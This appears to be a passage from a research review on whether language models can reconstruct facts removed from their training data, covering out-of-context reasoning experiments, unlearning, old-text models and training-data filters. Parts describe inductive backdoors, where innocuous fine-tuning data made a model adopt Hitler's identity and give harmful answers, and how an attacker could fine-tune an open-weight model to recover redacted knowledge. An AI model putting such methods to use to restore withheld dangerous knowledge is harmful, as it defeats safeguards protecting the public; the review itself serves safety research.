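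A test that forbids written reasoning will therefore underestimate how much a model can reconstruct from a redacted corpus. But written reasoning does not remove every obstacle. A two-hop question specifies which facts to connect, whereas someone looking for a withheld fact may have to work out the path. Balesni and colleagues also mention the reversal curse, the tendency of models that have learned a fact in one direction to fail when asked for it in the other. A model that has learned "Wyatt's father is Xavier" may be unable to list Xavier's children, so asking for the name of Camila's child could fail. Asking whether Wyatt is her child avoids the problem, because the model can start from Wyatt, recall his father's name, and compare it with the name of Camila's husband. A model may therefore confirm an answer that a user already suspects, even if it could not have produced that answer unprompted.

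## Inferring a removed fact from scattered hints

A developer can block every deduction of a fact and still leave plenty of evidence for it. In the sauce example, deleting the inventory stops the deduction, but hundreds of customer reviews still point towards fenugreek. Inferring a fact from many such hints, none of them conclusive alone, is the inductive form of out-of-context reasoning. Joining two stated facts is a different task because the model only has to connect facts that are already definite.

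*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives the example of training text that describes Mary as growing up in France, attending French schools and writing books in French, but never mentions her native language. A model should still infer that it is probably French.

### The unnamed cities

The founding experiments are in *Connecting the Dots*. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short questions and answers about the cities' locations. One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres, and another might place the city north of Kinshasa. The documents gave only information about each hidden city's position, not its name or country.

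The researchers compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the model couldn't just look for near neighbours. For each known city they wrote one question about distance and one about direction, each in five wordings, which makes 5,000 documents. Another 45 compared the hidden cities with one another, bringing the total to 5,045 documents per hidden city and 25,225 in all. To keep the model from matching distances memorized in pretraining, they added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred.

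They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 and five of GPT-4, then asked each copy which city a code stood for, which country it was in and what people ate there. The training documents contained no questions of this kind. When GPT-3.5 had to name the city without a list of options, it was right 56% of the time. The baseline was how often the model gave each city's name regardless of which code was in the question, so a model that always answered "Paris" would only match the baseline. Averaged over the five hidden cities, this baseline cannot exceed 20%.

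On five-option questions about food, GPT-3.5 gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a blind guess, even when the wrong dishes came from neighbouring countries. The original model might favour the right answer for some unrelated reason, so the researchers used it as the baseline for the multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuned copies consistently beat it. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on questions about the hidden cities. It also predicted distances to new cities more accurately, with a typical error of about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5.

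The models failed when the right answer was less famous than a nearby alternative. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The researchers chose five famous cities for this reason, so their 56% score describes a favourable case. A model biased toward one answer needs stronger evidence to reach another, which makes an obscure fact somewhat harder to infer when there is a well-known alternative.

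### How few distances would be enough

Trilateration is the method of locating a point by its distances from known points. Suppose that, on a flat map, town B is 10 kilometres east of town A, and town C is 10 kilometres north of A. A hidden place lies x kilometres east and y kilometres north of A. Its distance is 5 kilometres from A and √65 kilometres, or about 8.1, from B, so

x² + y² = 25

(x − 10)² + y² = 65.

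Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 100 − 20x = 40, so x is 3 and y is either 4 or −4. Three exact distances are enough to identify the place, because the distance from C would be about 6.7 kilometres if y is 4 and about 14.3 if y is −4.

The method also works on a globe. Represent each city by an arrow of length 1 from the Earth's centre, with three coordinates. If the hidden city is u, a known city is a, and the distance between them along the surface is d, then

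u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + u₃a₃ = cos(d/R),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres. Three known cities give three linear equations for the three coordinates of u. These have a single solution unless the known cities all lie on one great circle, such as the equator.

An ideal reasoner needs a few more distances when they are noisy. Suppose the hidden city is Paris and the reasoner has to rule out London, about 340 kilometres away. If the known cities lie in all directions, their distances to Paris and to London differ by about 220 kilometres on average. The random error is equally likely to take any value between −200 and 200 kilometres, a range of 400. Each reported distance therefore has about a 220/400, or 55%, chance of ruling out London. After five distances, the chance that London is still possible is 0.45⁵, or about 2%. Rounding would raise this chance a little, while the documents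 about directions would lower it. About ten distances should be enough to single out Paris among the large cities of its region.

GPT-3.5 saw 5,045 documents about each city and still gave the wrong name 44% of the time. That is several hundred times as many documents as an ideal reasoner would need. The true gap may be smaller, because the documents repeated each comparison in five wordings, and Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of documents that would work.

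This gap makes it hard to judge how many hints a developer has to remove. Deleting 99% of the distances would leave five for each city. GPT-3.5 might well fail with so few, but an ideal reasoner could still usually tell Paris from London.

### Coins, functions and parities

Treutlein and colleagues also tested four other kinds of hidden fact:

| Task | Contents of one training document | What the model had to infer |
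|---|---|---|
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function, such as x + 14 |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, with no name | Which two functions produced the data |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones is odd | Each hidden value |

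The researchers calculated that an ideal reasoner would need at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. In 122 flips, the two coins would produce about 85 and 98 heads on average, and each count would typically vary by about five. The models saw 1,500 flips of each coin, yet they all preferred the answer 80%, whichever coin they had seen.

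The models had still learned something about the difference. Those trained on the 80% coin gave that answer a higher probability, and the researchers could use these probabilities to correctly classify 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. An adversary may therefore recover more from a model's probabilities than from its answers alone, but in this case would also need other models trained on known coins for comparison.

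Results for functions varied in ways that are hard to explain. GPT-3.5 correctly defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but failed completely on x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3. It did well on functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which it is unlikely to have seen often in pretraining. On the mixture task, performance was poor but above the baseline, so having a name to attach the fact to may be helpful but not essential. On the parity task, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

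The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This worked worse on every task and essentially failed for cities, coins and parities. But they did not let the model write out any reasoning, and a current model that could do so might solve the equations.

### What training changes inside the model

If a model names Paris without writing out any steps, it must have made the inference elsewhere. Evans (2026) suggests in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* that part of the inference may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent the data.

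Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for this change in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They repeated the city and function tasks using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. They then examined what these matrices added to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. When they trained a single layer, the additions almost always lay along one direction. They also replaced the matrices with a single trained vector, which they added to the activations wherever the code name appeared, and this worked at least as well as LoRA.

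Their explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo that it uses to answer all kinds of questions about the city, so fine-tuning only has to push the code name towards it. This account is incomplete, because the trained vector was very different from the obvious candidate, the activations for the real name minus those for the code name. Repeating the training also produced noticeably different vectors.

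If the explanation is right, the city task is easier than reconstructing a method that a developer has removed. Gemma was pretrained on a great deal of text about Tokyo and lacked only the link to the code. A developer who withholds a method removes its description, so the model may have no existing concept to connect the hints to. The function task suggests that this is only a partial obstacle, since a model can assemble x + 883 from addition and a number, which it has already learned.

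Mehri and Schütze asked which existing knowledge supports new inferences. They took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary animals, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some of the places, without revealing the rule, and tested them on others. A model that had learned to answer "crab" for Paris could get Munich right only by using the fact that both are in Europe.

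Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly with whether a linear formula could recover the original answer from the model's activations before fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models). Whether the model could state the original facts predicted success less well, so asking a model what it knows is a poor way to find out which facts it can draw inferences from.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, propose a different mechanism, which also explains why models infer things that are false. They taught five models where invented people lived and, for a fifth of these people, which language they spoke. The models then ranked ten possible answers for each of the others. With real pairs, such as Paris and French, the correct answer was at or very near the top. The models also learned arbitrary pairs, such as a country and a programming language,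 though less reliably. Four examples of a pair could be enough for a model to learn it.

Their theory concerns two matrices in a transformer, the design behind current language models. The value matrix determines what information the model takes from a word, and the output matrix determines how that information affects the prediction. The model multiplies the two, so one combined matrix could do the same calculation. But Huang and colleagues found that a small transformer learned to make the inference when the matrices were separate and not when they were combined.

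A simplified version with two people shows why. A 1 means that the model links the person to the word, and x is the link that training never covers:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Training separate matrices favours a product with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be small when the rows follow a common pattern. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of this table is √((x − 1)² + 4), which is smallest when x is 1, so the model infers that Raul speaks French. Training a combined matrix instead favours a small sum of squares. Here that sum is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0, so the model infers nothing about Raul's language.

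The arithmetic is the same if the second column is "codes in Java". A model may then infer from Alice coding in Java that Raul does too, although living in Paris has nothing to do with it. A user who asks for a withheld fact could get such a false inference and would not be able to detect the mistake from the model's confidence.

### Harmless details and hidden identities

A model can also infer who or what the hints describe. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 details that matched the life of Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless and fitted many other people, and the data never named Hitler. The model still took on Hitler's identity and gave harmful answers on other subjects. But as with Paris, the model had already learned the answer in pretraining, and the researchers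 had withheld only the name that connected the details.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) looked for the same effect with political identities in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with measured, defensible right-leaning answers. The model's answers also moved right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them left. However, on a test of extreme views, the right-leaning model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 for right-wing content and from 0.11 to 0.31 for left-wing content. Some of the change was therefore a general drift towards extreme answers rather than an inference about which side the training data came from.

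Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found no such inference. Terry trained one copy of a model to favour about a hundred sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Both copies' political answers changed in similar ways, with no clear lean to either side. The comparison shows that most of the change had a cause other than the teams' regions, perhaps that the training had taught both copies to express opinions at all. Testing only the Southern copy could not have distinguished this effect from an inference about the South.

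*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model could use facts from its training data to infer the most plausible explanation for new observations, a process called abduction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. The researchers then put examples in the prompt, presented as the model's own earlier answers, and asked the model for its name.

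GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin, but both models struggled with the other names. GPT-4o became less likely to say Axolotl after seeing answers full of words that begin with vowels. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but describing it was easier because the examples were in the prompt. The models had read an explicit description of each chatbot, so their failures suggest that matching evidence to a stored fact can be difficult even when nobody has removed the fact.

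### Dense hints and ordinary text

Most of these experiments fine-tune a model on a small set of documents that are all about the same few hidden facts. A natural corpus would scatter such hints among billions of unrelated sentences, often without a consistent name to connect them. Treutlein and colleagues say this could make inference harder, but that the greater variety of pretraining text could also help.

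The effect can be fragile even with dense hints. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained extra matrices in every layer of Gemma, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on the city and function tasks. Training a single layer worked better, probably because it reduced overfitting. But when Graham and colleagues mixed generic data into their fine-tuning set, as critics of narrow training had recommended, the political shift persisted. Their mixture still diluted the hints far less than a pretraining corpus would.

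The best evidence from pretraining concerns grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they considered only the sentences that did not illustrate it directly and estimated which of these had most influenced the model's judgements. They then removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained again. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar sentences at random, even though the direct examples were still in the corpus.

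A model can therefore learn something from ordinary sentences that never show it directly. But a rule of grammar affects a huge number of sentences, while a secret spice affects only the reviews of one sauce. Oba and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a single fact by inserting invented words into the training text. The models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

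*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar work on facts. In two experiments from 2026, researchers removed or anonymized mentions of people and things before training, and the models learned fewer facts about them. But Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models still gave some correct answers when the corpus never mentioned the two halves of a fact together. They attributed this partly to related facts and partly to a general preference for certain answers. Only the correct answers that come from related facts would count as reconstruction, since guessing with the same preferences would produce the rest.

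The models in these experiments are all much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, and GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests that the ability may improve with scale. Someone with an open-weight model could also remove the dilution by collecting the relevant documents and fine-tuning only on those. That would recreate the dense conditions of the city task, but an attacker who had already found the hints would probably do better putting them in the prompt of a model that can write out its reasoning.

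## Rediscovering knowledge that no document contains

Even after a developer finds and deletes every hint about a fact, a model might rediscover it from general knowledge. This is hard to test on a current model, because its training text describes nearly every famous discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how misleading such a test can be. A 20-billion-parameter model read about five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented, and had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did for Lorentz's theory of the ether. It was right in 87% of trials when the prompt used the real names, but in only 48%, no better than chance, when arbitrary labels replaced them. There were only 60 trials of each kind, but the model seems to have remembered the outcomes instead of judging the explanations.

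### Models trained on old text

One remedy is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. This redacts by date, withholding everything people learned after a cutoff year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Michael Hla tried something similar in 2026 with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, and asked it to reason about why pre-1900 physics couldn't explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough. In the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla reports a score of 0.58 on a set of such problems and names a later version as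 the best. The card gives no scale for the score, so 0.58 can't be read as the share of problems the model solved. Hla concluded that the model is too small for meaningful reasoning.

Tests by other researchers support that verdict. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several models trained on old text on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions. GPT-1900 answered 23.9% correctly, about the score expected from guessing among four options, while a modern model of similar size scored 51.6%. If a model can't answer grade-school science questions, its failure to find quantum theory is very weak evidence about whether the theory could be found from the text of 1900.

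A success would also have been hard to interpret. According to Hla's card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics reasoning models build on a version with extra training on physics texts from before 1905, and Max Planck had proposed in 1900 that energy comes in quanta. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written. It then received rewards for its reasoning about physics, which could have steered it towards modern ideas if whoever set the rewards knew the right answers. Hla trained a separate physics version on pre-1900 text only, which removes the problem of the later physics texts but not the other two.

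Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether models of this kind could learn to program in Python, a language invented decades after the cutoff. They put a few example programs in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some understanding of inverse operations, but the prompt supplied almost the whole answer. Scores rose slowly but steadily as the models got larger.

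Luo and colleagues trained the third model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. They measured each model's knowledge of events before and after its cutoff, but did not test TypewriterLM on rediscovery.

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | Talkie-1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of text | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters | 3.29 billion | 7.24 billion | 13 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
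| ARC-Challenge | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Earlier events known | 13.5% | 20.3% | 53.3% |
| Later events known | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The last two rows count the events for which a model's chat version gave a correct detail that was not in the question. A correct detail about a later event could be a lucky guess, but some came from later text that the filter missed. TypewriterLM correctly stated that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of reports on American minerals that began in 1882. The library catalogue dated every volume to that year, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Talkie had similar leaks. A smaller version described Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the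 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

The low percentages in the last row understate the problem, because these models also fail to recall most of what their developers meant them to learn. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalled the later events in its corpus at the same rate, its score of 0.6% on later events would imply that about 3% of them were in the corpus. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and so is harder to recall, or lower, if some of the correct answers were guesses.

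Failures are also hard to interpret. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge than a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web text, and removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. Levine and colleagues partly blame errors in the scanned text. In their experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones. The format of the test also matters. In *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), models trained only on old text did best when the researchers measured the probability they gave to real answers from the period, but commercial models wrote better answers. A test of rediscovery that grades only written answers could miss some of what an old-text model can infer.

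### Removing one result from a modern model

Yang proposes starting with a capable modern model, which would avoid the weakness of models trained on old text. The model would unlearn a result and its forget-closure, which is everything that states the result or leads to it, and would then have to derive the result again. The forget-closure includes much more than a minimal removal set.

Yang would measure how often the model succeeds, how much of the forget-closure it still reveals under questioning, and how well it does on unrelated tasks. If the model still reveals the forget-closure, its success may be recall rather than rediscovery, and poor results on unrelated tasks would suggest that it is damaged rather than just missing the withheld knowledge. Yang also suggests that researchers could eventually use the same kind of test to see whether a model can derive a physics equation from more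 fundamental laws.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, have since turned the idea into an experiment. They took three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and made separate copies unlearn each of 20 well-known algorithms by rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, 90% to 96% of answers to direct questions revealed nothing about it. They then set programming problems that required the missing algorithm, with a time limit that a slower method would exceed. The model could run code, submit a solution, read its own criticism of a failed attempt and try again.

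Without hints, none of the three models ever recovered nine of the 20 algorithms. The best of them, Gemma-4-12B, recovered 11. These are four of its results, as the share of 128 attempts that succeeded:

| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (finds the run of numbers with the largest sum) | 98.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Dijkstra (finds shortest routes) | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
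| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (searches text) | 0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen (multiplies matrices) | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |

The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings and none of the six with the highest ratings. Criticism of failed attempts raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the model recovered the same number of algorithms either way.

Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind. They also removed only the target algorithm, not its whole forget-closure, so a copy without Dijkstra's algorithm could still retain Prim's, which solves a different problem in a very similar way. The problem statement also specified the method's speed, which revealed that such a method existed.

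Other errors could make the results understate how much a model can reconstruct. Gemma scored 82.2% on a mathematics competition before unlearning and 68.0% on average afterwards. The copy trained to unlearn the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning workers to jobs, scored only 53.3%, so its failure to reinvent that algorithm may partly reflect general damage. The results are therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit, and they come from fairly small models.

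In a second test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and stopped four models from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by 23 percentage points on average. The models had evidently been using the name to retrieve the method, even when the task was to solve a problem. A model trained without any text about an algorithm would not have its name to use.

### The Nth Country Experiment

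People have also tried to reconstruct withheld knowledge. In May 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began testing whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory hired three physicists, D.A. Dobson, D.N. Pipkorn and R.W. Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

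The experiment ended in April 1967. According to a State Department notice published by the National Security Archive, three physicists working part-time produced a workable design in about three years. The Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) puts the total effort at three person-years and reports that the design was considered "credible". The participants later learned that the device, if built, would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The government partly declassified the laboratory's summary report in 1995.

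Nobody built or tested the device. *Weekly Document 8: Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, stresses that a design on paper is very little compared with producing the material and assembling a weapon. The experiment also can't show how much the physicists deduced and how much they found in public documents, because nobody had first searched those documents for missed copies of the secret information. The physicists knew from the start that the problem had a solution, because such weapons already worked.

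Even so, this is good evidence that secrecy about a design may only delay a trained team. It also puts the delay at roughly three years of skilled work. That is a useful baseline for a language model, since the important question is how much of that time a model would save, and for whom.

### New mathematics

The strongest models of 2026 have found results that were in no corpus. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 proposal about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) mentions two more cases. Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, under which every polynomial function in a certain class has an inverse that is also polynomial. OpenAI's models contributed to a construction in which the equations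 for three-dimensional fluid flow break down after a finite time.

A missed copy can't explain these answers, because nobody had written them down. They show that a model can derive distant results in the deductive closure, including some that specialists had failed to find for decades. A withheld theorem may well be easier to find than these were, since at least one person has already proved it. The failures of GPT-1900 and of Zhao's small models are therefore weak evidence that a leading model couldn't reconstruct knowledge entailed by the retained data.

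The comparison with redaction is still imperfect. Mathematicians had published a great deal about each of these problems, and much of that work would belong to the forget-closure that Yang wants to remove. They had also stated the conjectures, so the models knew what to look for. And a list of successes leaves out the problems that models failed to solve, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

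Mathematicians are also given their axioms, whereas physicists sometimes have to propose new ones. The year's mathematical results therefore don't refute Zahavy (2026), who argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of proposing them. The assumptions can't be deduced, because deduction starts from them, and Zahavy argues that there was too little data in Einstein's time to infer them by finding patterns.

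Hassabis's test could refute it, but only with a much better model trained on old text, and the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which should be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than the ones that settled the conjectures, so its failure would leave the question open.

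### Facts that reasoning can't supply

A model's success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that it can reconstruct contingent facts, which someone has to observe. It might use chemistry to work out which spices smell of maple syrup, but not how many grams of fenugreek the cook puts in the secret sauce.

Many scientific facts lie between the entailed and the contingent. Uzunoglu and colleagues use the word frontier for statements that the training data makes more plausible without settling whether they are true. A model that ventures into the frontier will produce falsehoods along with discoveries. If the statements it proposes are true with probability γ on average, then

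expected discoveries / expected falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery. At γ = 0.1, it produces nine, and someone has to find out which claims are true. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this with almost no effort, but for a chemical process, each check may take several days in a laboratory.

Researchers tested two open-weight models on materials that first appeared in a database after the models' training data ended, another form of redaction by date. Each prompt gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a partial description of the crystal structure, and the model had to name the exact formula. Models found more of the new materials when more of their fine-tuning examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once in the data. This held even when the researchers fixed the number of examples and the number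 of different combinations. The amount of text that remains on a subject may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can infer from it, since a few varied examples could be more useful than many repetitive ones.

### The abilities that make a model useful

These results suggest a reason not to rely on redaction. Scientists and engineers want models that can combine evidence from different fields, derive results that no document states, and learn from failed attempts. A model needs the same abilities to rediscover withheld knowledge. A developer could prevent rediscovery by weakening these abilities, or by removing so much general science that the model has nothing to reason from, but either would destroy much of the model's value. If developers keep improving their models, each new one will be able to recover more from the same retained corpus.

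The argument is sound for entailed knowledge, but these abilities depend partly on knowledge of the subject. In tests by Uzunoglu and colleagues, models trained to propose changes to DNA sequences found far fewer materials than models trained on materials data. Zhao's models relied heavily on the names of algorithms they had already learned. A general ability to reason may therefore be less useful in a field from which a developer has removed most of the text, though the strongest models could depend less on subject knowledge.

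The other reply is that a strong enough model will rediscover the knowledge, but redaction still makes this harder. This protects against weaker models, which may be the only ones an attacker can download and run without supervision. Without hints, Zhao's three models recovered 6, 10 and 11 of the 20 algorithms, although the two best had solved almost every problem before unlearning.

Redaction also protects against less skilled users. An expert can break a problem into steps, recognize a promising answer and test it, while a novice given ten confidently worded proposals may be unable to tell which is right. Zhao's hints show how much the user's knowledge can matter. Given step-by-step instructions, Gemma recovered each of the 20 algorithms at least once, but only someone who already knew the method could have written those instructions. A general hint, which requires much less expertise,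 raised the number from 11 to 14.

How long this protection lasts depends on how quickly stronger models become available. In the Nth Country Experiment, three physicists needed about three years of part-time work to produce their design. A model that shortened this by a few weeks would change little, but one that could guide a novice through the whole design would remove most of the protection that secrecy provided.

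## Removing documents and passages from training data

How long redaction delays someone depends on how completely a developer can remove a subject and how easily someone else can put it back. Researchers have measured both by training models from scratch with and without text on a subject. Small models contain too little knowledge about real weapons for a useful test, so most of these studies withhold text on a substitute subject, such as medicine or published virology.

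### How a filter works

Running a large model over an entire corpus would take too much computation, so a filter usually begins with a simpler check. O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million documents to sort for the main stage of training, and they wanted to withhold research that serves as a fairly harmless substitute for knowledge about biological weapons. They first used simple string matching to check each document against a blocklist of technical terms. To build the list, they had a language model collect terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, then kept the 6,178 that were specific enough to it. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.6% of the total, went into the training set without further checks.

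The other 8.4% went to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text belongs to the withheld subject. The filter removes any document that scores above a threshold set by the developer. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so a document could be removed even if the classifier gave it only about a 1% chance of belonging to the subject. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computing as training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version with no classifier, which removed every document that contained two blocked terms.

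Removing a whole document because of a few words also discards its harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of a page about growing vegetables in water that mentions food poisoning in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or discard the entire page, while a token filter can target just the medical words. Rathi and Radford tested two ways to do this. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces the words with a placeholder, so they never appear in the input. Masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model may still learn something from the masked words as context.

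A token filter has to consider context, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. To get labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can describe in words. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

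### Mistakes in both directions

A false negative is a document about the withheld subject that the filter keeps, and it may contain the target fact. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus of 100,000 name the secret spice in the sauce. With a low threshold, the filter finds 98% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. With a high threshold, it finds 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

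| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Documents naming the spice that the filter removes | 98 | 80 |
| Documents naming the spice that it misses | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless documents that it removes | 1,998 | 100 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 4.7% | 44% |

At the low threshold, the filter removes about 20 harmless documents for each target document because the subject is rare. Researchers often summarize a classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of removals that are correct) with recall (the share of target documents found). The F1 score is 0.09 at the low threshold and 0.57 at the high one, although the high threshold leaves ten times as many documents that name the spice. A developer who wants to hide one fact should be wary of choosing a threshold by F1. Rathi and Radford chose thresholds this way in their main experiments to compare methods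 fairly, and they found that a lower threshold can make even a poor classifier an effective filter.

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist found 98% of the target documents in their tests, and 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. More than a third of the test documents were on the subject, so precision was probably much lower in the real corpus. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, their classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the documents, compared with 8.4% for the blocklist alone. This suggests roughly nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed were harmless. If a million of the 410 million documents were on the subject, the blocklist would miss 20,000 of them.

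A classifier that does well on test documents may still filter training data poorly. In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier, from a list of dangerous names to a large model with written instructions. They tested most of them on artificial documents written by language models. The large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the best F1 score at 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on everything. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. When the researchers combined the two into a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the artificial documents were too different from real ones, and they used the small classifier alone.

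### What filtering whole documents achieved

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. In a second version, the researchers hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answers. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

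| Filter | Options shown | Options hidden | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and neither filter clearly harmed general ability.

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's study, where the filtered model's margin over chance was a third lower than the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model had little of the targeted knowledge to begin with, and the researchers had chosen a threshold that kept harmless chemistry and biology in the training data. Scores on tests of harmless subjects did not fall significantly, though the mathematics scores were noisy across thresholds.

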